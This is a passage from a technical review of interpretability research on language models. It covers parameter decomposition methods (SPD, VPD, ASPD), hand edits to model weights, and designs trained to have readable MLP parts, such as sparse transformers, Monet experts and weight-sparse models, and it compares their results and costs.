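Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits all of a network's weights into components, each as large as the whole network. It trains them to add up to the original weights and keeps only the components with the highest estimated influence on each batch of examples. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) needs much less memory because its components are rank-one. It also trains a second network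 to predict which components are needed on each input.

Researchers had mostly tried both methods on toy networks. Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first MLP layer, they found two subcomponents that were active only on Bryant's name and one that was active only on "Woods". They then suppressed these directions in the original weights:

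W′ = W − (ŵᵀWr̂) ŵr̂ᵀ

Here ŵ and r̂ are a subcomponent's write and read directions, scaled to length one. After the edit, an input along r̂ produces no output along ŵ. This can remove more than the subcomponent, because other parts of W may also turn input along r̂ into output along ŵ.

The edits made the correct sport much less likely for the targeted athlete and had little effect on the other athlete. For Bryant, editing the pieces for both his first and last names caused the largest drop. Christensen and Smith also tested the edit on 100 synthetic facts to show that it was not just fitted to single examples.

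They suggest they may have found where the network stores these facts, much earlier than the middle layers that causal tracing points to. The edit may instead stop the model from recognising the name. When they asked the edited model for the most famous athlete in golf, it still answered "Tiger Woods", but this prompt doesn't distinguish between the two explanations because the name appears only in the answer. Asking the model for other facts about Woods would be a better test.

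Another risk of decomposing a model on only two sentences is that training can build a new computation that gives the right answers. It can do this because most of the weights have no role in those sentences, which leaves spare pieces to build with. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random subset of the matrices at a time, so that the pieces had to work alongside the original weights.

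### Training against worst-case ablations

Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a small but complete language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives each subcomponent a causal importance *g* at each token. A value of 1 means the subcomponent is necessary at that token, and 0 means that weakening or removing it there should not change the output.

To train the importance values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

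m = g + (1 − g)ρ

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1, so the piece stays at full strength. If g is 0, the mask equals ρ and can take any value from 0 to 1. The training loss includes the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model. It also includes a penalty on the importance values, so that VPD marks as few pieces as possible as needed.

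Switching off all the unneeded pieces at once would be easier, but it can hide pieces that matter. Suppose one piece raises a token's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both has no effect, so both would seem unimportant if they were only tested together. An engineer who then removed just one would change the logit by 3. VPD requires the output to stay the same for every combination of masks, so both pieces count as important.

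Testing every combination is impossible, so SPD chooses ρ at random, but this seldom produces the most damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore uses both random masks and masks that an optimiser adjusts to do as much damage as possible.

This should also prevent feature splitting. Suppose VPD splits one general piece into many narrow ones that read and write similar directions, and marks only one as needed on each text. The masks would leave some of the others partly on, and their extra output would distort the result. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with between half and four times the usual number of pieces, and the number that VPD used stayed about the same, whereas with transcoders it grew.

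The opposite problem is that one piece may do two unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, a subcomponent did one job when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is important. If that number is N, the penalty is proportional to

N × log₂(1 + N)

The penalty is about 4,609 for one piece that is fully important on 512 tokens. For two pieces that are important on 256 tokens each, the total is about 4,099, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty by 11%.

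The last part of the loss keeps the remainder matrix Δ small. Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the learned pieces. Adding it to the pieces gives exactly W, but nobody has interpreted Δ.

### A four-layer model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were in use by the end of training. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token position, or about 8.5 per matrix.

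The decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

The table shows the model's loss when subcomponents replace the original matrices, without the remainder Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

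| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrices | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces of the decomposed weights add up to very nearly the original model. But a model with only the pieces that VPD marks as needed is about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Leaving the other pieces on at random strengths works better than removing them, so they must contribute something.

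Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD subcomponents or transcoders. With the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less. This comparison favours VPD because it was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's output. When they gave both methods the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it held up better when the test differed from the training objective.

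The decomposition is much less reliable under deliberate attack. The researchers used an optimiser to select which supposedly unneeded pieces to weaken or remove, with each piece treated the same way across a whole batch of text. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, removing the six vowel neurons from Llama-3.1-8B gave a median divergence of about 5 on the passages that depend on them.

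Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. The unused pieces each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. But if an optimiser removes only the pieces pushing in one direction, the noise from the rest can add up to a large error, even if the decomposition is sound.

An engineer is unlikely to choose such a combination by accident. The researchers give the example of erasing biology by removing the pieces that matter only in biological texts. There is no reason to expect those pieces to line up with the noise in a text about something else. This argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test the erasure, and they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

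### Removing pieces from a prediction

An example in the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how misleading an easy ablation test can be. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction with the others switched off. They found a set of six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose the strengths of the other subcomponents instead of switching them off, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that guarded against such choices kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst case lowered the probability to 0.443.

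The six pieces can produce "her" on their own, but they cannot suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely. The researchers think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, because that work tests a set of components by removing everything else. Someone planning an edit could see six pieces on a map and wrongly assume that changing the others is safe.

A small set of subcomponents can still be useful for removing a behaviour. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues lowered this to 0.158 by removing one subcomponent of the MLP output matrix in the last layer, and to 0.243 by removing only one in the layer before it. Removing both lowered it to 0.046, and other closing symbols became more likely than ">".

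The first removal divides the odds of ">" by 6.4, and the second divides them by 3.8. If the effects are independent, removing both should divide the odds by about 24, which gives a probability of 0.048, very close to the measured one. This is only one prompt, but the match is notable because self-repair often makes such predictions inaccurate.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote a subcomponent by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the colon. The edit had to leave other uses of the colon alone, so it could not simply make the model predict "o" after every colon.

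They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active on the first character of an emoticon and had little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. They picked one, which an automatic system had labelled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". They kept its read vector r and replaced its write vector w with one that points along the unembedding row for "o":

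W′ = W − (w + αû)rᵀ

Here û is the unembedding row scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. The edit subtracts wrᵀ to remove the old piece and adds −αûrᵀ as the new one. The new piece has a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading is negative when it is active. For example, if α is 3 and the reading is −2, the new piece adds 6û to the residual stream, which raises the logit of "o".

Unlike a ROME edit, this one depends on interpretation. We can predict when the edit will act from the subcomponent's label and what it will do from the unembedding. As intended, the edited model gave "o" a high probability after the first character of an emoticon.

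The researchers measured side effects in two ways. Both use the KL divergence between the original and edited models:

- Surrounding divergence covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each place where the subcomponent is important.
- Global divergence covers tokens from the whole dataset where the subcomponent is not important.

They compared the edit with LoRAs on the same matrix, trained on either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was a token where the subcomponent was important, plus the 20 tokens on either side. The LoRAs learned to predict "o" after that token and to leave the other predictions unchanged. The researchers varied the weight of the second goal for the LoRAs and α for the hand edit to compare side effects at similar levels of success.

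LoRAs trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on surrounding tokens, but larger ones on the rest of the dataset. When trained on 947 examples, they had smaller side effects than the hand edit on both.

Emoticons are easy to find in ordinary text, so 947 examples would not be hard to collect. The hand edit needs no examples of its own, but it needs the decomposition, which took 400,000 training steps. An engineer could reuse that decomposition for many edits. Bushnaq and colleagues see the most promise where labelled data is hard to get or where someone needs to understand the edit.

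The measures may be slightly unfair to the LoRAs. Five other subcomponents also respond to emoticons, so the chosen one may not be important for every emoticon. Success is measured only where the chosen subcomponent is active. If a LoRA correctly turns an emoticon elsewhere into a surprised face, the global measure counts this as a side effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the first editing method they tried. One more layer follows the edited one, and its response to the new vector may cause some of the side effects. They suggest looking for a write direction that does not affect this layer, or training a LoRA whose read direction comes from a subcomponent.

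The experiment also lacks a simpler baseline, since Bushnaq and colleagues compared their edit only with LoRAs. An engineer could average the MLP activations at the start of a few emoticons, turn the average into a read direction with ROME's formula, and write the same vector û. If this worked as well, the edit would not need a decomposition.

### Choosing weight pieces with activation features

VPD evaluates each piece by how ablating it changes the model's final predictions. In a deep model, that signal has to pass back through many layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposes a more local method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), and tests it on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

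ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and a set of weight pieces at the same time. Each SAE feature has one weight piece of its own. When the feature is active, it opens a gate that lets the piece contribute, and when the feature is inactive, the gate is closed. The estimated output of the matrix is

ŷ = sum of (r_c · x)w_c over all active features *c*

An average of 32 features are active at each token. Training minimises two errors together:

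loss = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖h − ĥ‖²

The first term compares the estimate with the matrix's real output. The second compares the residual stream h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, which encourages the gates to correspond to meaningful features. Neither term requires running the rest of the model. A transcoder is the special case where the same vector opens the gate and sets how strongly the piece writes.

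ASPD's parts are easier to interpret than VPD's in larger models. Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts on which a part was active and one text from a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% with VPD, the same as guessing. In GPT-2 small, it succeeded 68% of the time with ASPD and 37% with VPD. VPD's score rose to 53% when the researchers ignored tokens with low importance values, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend.

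But ASPD has no loss that makes the pieces add up to W. The pieces only have to give the right output in the combinations that the gates select. An engineer can still subtract a piece from W, but that piece may never have been part of W.

A weight edit also has no gate. In the decomposition, a piece contributes only when its feature is active, but subtracting the piece from W changes the output by −(r_c · x)w_c on every token where r_c · x is not zero, including tokens where the gate would have been closed. VPD has the same problem in principle, but it trains the pieces so that removing them where they are not needed has little effect on the output.

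Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's two requirements to the transcoder version: that the pieces sum to W, and that ablating unneeded pieces leaves the output unchanged. Most results got worse, so they left both requirements out of ASPD. They still think the ablation requirement could be valuable, but would take more work to adapt to their method.

### How well the edits hit their targets

To test weight editing, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each matrix they had decomposed. They picked one of its features as a target and estimated which weight pieces affected it most. They then subtracted between 1 and 50 of those pieces from the matrix and measured

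localisation = change in target feature / (change in target feature + change in all other features)

A score of 1 means only the target changed. A second test involved editing up to 50 target features at once. Each score was also divided by the score for removing the same number of random pieces, which the table gives in brackets.

| Method and number of targets | GPT-2 small, MLP input matrix | Gemma-2-2B, MLP output matrix | Qwen-3-8B, attention output matrix |
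|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD, one | 0.040 (3.1×) | 0.013 (2.7×) | 0.053 (6.7×) |
| Transcoder version, one | 0.049 (3.0×) | 0.012 (4.3×) | 0.050 (2.5×) |
| VPD, one | 0.017 (0.9×) | 0.004 (0.5×) | 0.020 (0.9×) |
| ASPD, sets of 1 to 50 | 0.022 (2.8×) | 0.008 (1.8×) | 0.044 (11.1×) |
| Transcoder version, sets of 1 to 50 | 0.027 (2.4×) | 0.008 (4.0×) | 0.039 (2.0×) |
| VPD, sets of 1 to 50 | 0.015 (0.9×) | 0.004 (0.4×) | 0.017 (0.8×) |

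The best ratios, 6.7 and 11.1, come from an attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, so they are not evidence about editing MLP layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest model with an MLP test, ASPD and the transcoder version had almost the same localisation, but the transcoder version had better ratios.

Even on Qwen, ASPD's higher ratio is due more to its lower random baseline than to more precise edits. With one target, ASPD scored 0.053 and the transcoder version scored 0.050, which is nearly the same. Random edits scored about 0.008 with ASPD's pieces and about 0.020 with the transcoder version's.

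All the scores are low in absolute terms. The target feature accounted for about 5% of the total change at best, and about 1% in Gemma's MLP layer. This is partly because the total covers tens of thousands of features, some of which are probably related to the target. The average also includes edits that removed 50 pieces to change a single feature, which we expect to be imprecise.

VPD did no better than random edits in any of the three models. The method may not scale, or these particular runs may have gone badly. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, especially of its learning rates and the penalty on importance, but Cao and colleagues used the same learning rates and penalty for all three. In Gemma, VPD's pieces were active on largely overlapping sets of tokens, which suggests that training had not separated them.

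The test could also miss important side effects. It measures changes only on tokens where a target feature is active, so it doesn't show what an edit does to the rest of the text, where the missing gate might matter most. Because the SAE reads the output of the edited matrix directly, the scores also don't show whether the model's predictions changed. Bushnaq and colleagues' global KL divergence would measure changes in predictions across all the text. Cao and colleagues could apply it to their edits of Gemma's MLP matrix and to a LoRA trained to make the same change, then compare the results.

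## Models trained to have readable MLP parts

Some researchers train models to have sparse or specialised MLP parts from the start. The methods described so far look for parts in a finished model that was trained only to make good predictions. When the parts are built in during training, an edit acts on a real part of the model, whereas Mixture of Decoders and transcoders only approximate a finished layer.

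Edits to these models have often had smaller side effects than similar edits to ordinary ones. But the tests used fairly small models, and one of the designs needs at least a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary model.

### Keeping only a few neurons active

The simplest change is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. The main model in *Sparse Transformer*, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each of its five MLP layers, and a TopK rule keeps only the eight strongest at each token. A language model given a description of a neuron could predict with 86.6% accuracy which new texts activate it, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss (guessing gives 50%).

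The researchers also steered the model with one neuron. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They set a neuron for hunger to −5 times its activation, and "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This result fits the neuron's label, but it comes from only one prompt. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative unless someone edits it, so setting it to zero would have been a better test of what the model normally uses the neuron for.

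### Units that combine two conditions

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds each MLP unit from two detectors:

A = sigmoid(w_A · x), B = sigmoid(w_B · x)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Half of the units have the activation A × B, which is high when both conditions hold. The other half have A × (1 − B), which is high when A holds and B does not. Training sets what each unit writes, without restrictions.

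A detector is easier to name if its value v is usually close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5. This backfired. Averaged over a text, with μ as the mean of v,

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

A detector that is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A detector stuck at 0 also has zero penalty and is easier to learn. With this penalty, only 2% of the MLP detectors were both decisive and responsive to the text.

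To fix this, Oskin added a second penalty, max(0, 1 − variance/0.003), which applies only to detectors that hardly vary. A detector that is fully on for 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, so the penalty does not affect detectors for concepts that rare. The share of good detectors rose to 25%, and it reached 78% when each unit could also learn its own blend of the logical operation and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. These shares are somewhat fragile, because many detectors are just above the variance cutoff and the share can change by tens of percentage points during training.

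### Editing a single unit

To edit a unit, Oskin adds a multiple of a token's embedding to the unit's output vector, which makes the token more likely whenever the unit is active. Oskin compared this with the same edit to neurons in a conventional GELU model. Both models have 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Oskin scaled the edits to have equal effects on the target token, then measured the KL divergence at positions where the edited unit was inactive.

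In the first six layers, these side effects were only 1.4 to 2.9 times smaller than in the conventional model. They were 184 times smaller in layers seven to nine, and 52 times smaller in the last three.

The large ratios depend on counting only the positions where the unit is inactive. A unit whose activation is practically zero writes practically nothing, whatever its write vector is. Over all positions, the average divergence was 0.019 for the new units and 0.026 for GELU neurons. Editing a new unit therefore changes the output by a similar amount overall to editing a GELU neuron, but at fewer positions. The measure doesn't assess whether the change is appropriate at those positions.

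Side effects were smaller for units that were decisive and rarely active, but tended to be larger for units whose write vectors promoted a recognisable group of tokens. Readable labels therefore don't seem to explain the advantage. A stronger baseline would use the conventional model's most rarely active neurons.

An edit can also make a token more likely without making the model behave as if the token had been mentioned. For "France", Oskin measured how far the model's predictions diverged from those it makes after a real mention. The divergence was 0.77 before any edit. Adding a difference-in-means vector in a middle layer reduced it to 0.45, but adding the token's embedding late in the network raised it to between 13 and 30.

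### One unit for "king" and "France"

Oskin also turned one unit in the middle of the network into a detector for contexts that mention both "king" and "France". To do this, Oskin set A's reading vector to a difference-in-means direction for contexts that mention "king", and B's to one for "France". On new texts, A × B reached 0.35 when both words were present and was zero otherwise.

Oskin argues, a little too strongly, that a GELU neuron cannot do this because it adds up its inputs before applying its nonlinear function. Suppose "king" and "France" each add 1 to a ReLU neuron's input, and the neuron has a bias of −1.5. Either word alone gives −0.5 and both together give 0.5, so the neuron is active only for the pair. But if a strong mention of "king" adds 2, the neuron is active without "France". Oskin's unit avoids this error because A can never exceed 1, and multiplying it by a B of zero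 still gives zero. The gated neurons in most current models also multiply two readings, so an engineer could try a similar edit there, although those readings have no upper limit.

The experiment measured the activation A × B, not the edited model's text output. In the version with learned blends, a unit also has a GELU part that depends only on the first condition, so the unit's full output may separate the cases less cleanly.

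Installing a detector overwrites whatever the unit did before. This probably does little harm, since removing any one "A and B" unit had almost no effect on the model's loss. But removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65, so the model depends on these units as a group, though not on any single one. Existing concepts are therefore hard to edit, and changing one concept typically meant editing a group of 562 units that were active together.

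Oskin reduced this overlap by penalising correlations between detectors during training. Oskin could then edit a concept through a single unit, with side effects of about 0.0001 instead of 0.002 to 0.014. Prediction quality did not get worse, but the share of decisive, responsive detectors fell from 78% to 62%.

### Removing experts from Monet

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, divide each MLP layer into 262,144 small experts, and a router chooses which ones to use at each token. Storing them all separately would take too much memory, so the model assembles them from shared halves. In one version, expert (i, j) computes

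V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

Each expert combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, so there are 512 × 512 possible experts. Removing one expert requires blocking its combination of halves, because deleting the weights of either half would also damage 511 other experts.

To remove a subject, the researchers blocked the experts whose routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. They did this for each of 14 subject areas in the MMLU knowledge test, then measured accuracy on all 14. They tried similar removals on three other models. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

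| Model | Parts removed | Target subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | Specialised experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-style model, 1.3 billion | MLP neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| OLMoE, 6.9 billion | Most active expert | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE features | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Monet's removals were by far the most selective, but the comparison is unfair to the SAE features because their tests included the SAE's reconstruction error. In those tests, for example, accuracy on business questions fell by 7.7 to 9.6 points whichever subject the researchers removed. The patching recipe described earlier would have avoided this error.

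The removals were also far from complete. Monet's accuracy on MMLU was only about 35% before the removals, and guessing gives 25%, so a drop of 2.7 points is roughly a quarter of its lead over guessing. The drop ranged from 5.5 points for chemistry to 0.4 for the category "Other".

Removing programming languages worked better. Park and colleagues used a version of Monet trained on code and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts. The table again gives falls in percentage points.

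| Language removed | That language | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.6 | 1.1 |
| PHP | 26.6 | 1.1 |
| Java | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| Lua | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| C++ | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| JavaScript | 9.1 | 1.4 |

This is a demanding test of removal because a single success in 100 attempts counts against it. Some side effects are larger than the averages. For example, removing Java lowered the Python score by 5.3 points.

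To reduce toxic output, the researchers removed the experts whose use correlated most with toxicity scores. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of toxic output after toxic prompts from 92.6% to 76.8% and left the average score on eight general benchmarks at 47.8%. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 56.4% and the benchmark average to 46.7%.

Park and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring the removed knowledge back, a test many erasure methods fail. They tested only removal and did not try steering. *Monet*, a LessWrong post explaining the paper of the same name, suggests training a version in which each router picks only one expert. An experimenter could then swap that expert for another without disturbing the rest of the routing.

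Even very small experts may not each have a single meaning. A reader's comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report from a developer of similar models, gives an example in which one unit alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Removing the "dog" unit would then damage "bird" as well. The developer replied that such combinations are possible because up to 12 experts can be active in each layer of the current design, and planned to test for them.

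### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the weights sparse as well as the activations. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

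On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits that Gao and colleagues found were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, needs only two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

The researchers used another circuit to predict mistakes. This circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should start closing long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The experiment changed the input rather than a component, but predicting the failure from the circuit is stronger evidence than explaining it afterwards.

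### Steering an ordinary model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to control an ordinary one. They trained a four-layer sparse model to match an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Part of the training loss penalized predictions that differed from the existing model's when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

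They then chose one entry of the sparse model's residual stream with a clear meaning. If s is its value on the current prompt and s′ its value on a contrasting prompt, the change to the ordinary model is

Δ = strength × (s′ − s) × d

where d is the bridge's vector for that entry, rescaled to suit the ordinary model. The strength runs from 0 to 1, so the change never exceeds the natural difference between the two prompts. Many steering experiments search over much larger strengths.

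In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Moving the entry for the type of quotation mark towards its "single" value made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the other test, the prompt ended in "return True", so a new line should come next. The researchers took an entry that the last MLP layer reads and moved it towards its value for "while True". This made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker.

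These preliminary results show that a part of a sparse model can supply a working steering vector for an ordinary one. Both tests involved a choice between two tokens, so they provide little evidence about side effects. A difference-in-means vector from the same pairs of prompts might work as well, and would not require training a second model.

### The cost in capability and computation

The price of built-in interpretability varies widely between designs:

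| Design | Largest model edited or steered | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Transformer* | Five layers, 8,192 neurons each | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
| Oskin's logical units | 125 million parameters | No clear loss of quality |
| Monet | 1.4 billion parameters | Benchmark averages 0.6 to 1.7 points lower |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small models trained on code | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |

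Oskin trained each version only once, so small differences in quality could be due to chance. Training also became unstable when more than about half of an MLP layer consisted of purely logical units. Monet's figures are for its better version, compared with LLaMA-style models that had 7% to 9% fewer parameters and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text. The gap was largest for the largest model (4.1 billion parameters) when prompts included five worked examples.

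Weight-sparse models are computationally inefficient mainly because GPUs are built to multiply dense matrices. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for dense matrices can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that can skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain a whole frontier model.

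All of these editing results come from models far below the scale of leading commercial systems. Even Gemma 2 2B, which is small by current standards, was trained on 20 times as much text as Monet. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a larger attempt, Steerling-8B, but it is a type of diffusion model, so it is not a direct test of the MLP designs above.

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP layer into experts to save computation, may provide some of the same benefit at scale. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a single neuron inside an expert often detects a concept almost as well as a larger group does, while single neurons in MLP layers without experts do much worse. But detecting a concept is easier than controlling it. When Park and colleagues removed whole experts from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, other subjects suffered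 almost half as much damage as the target subject.
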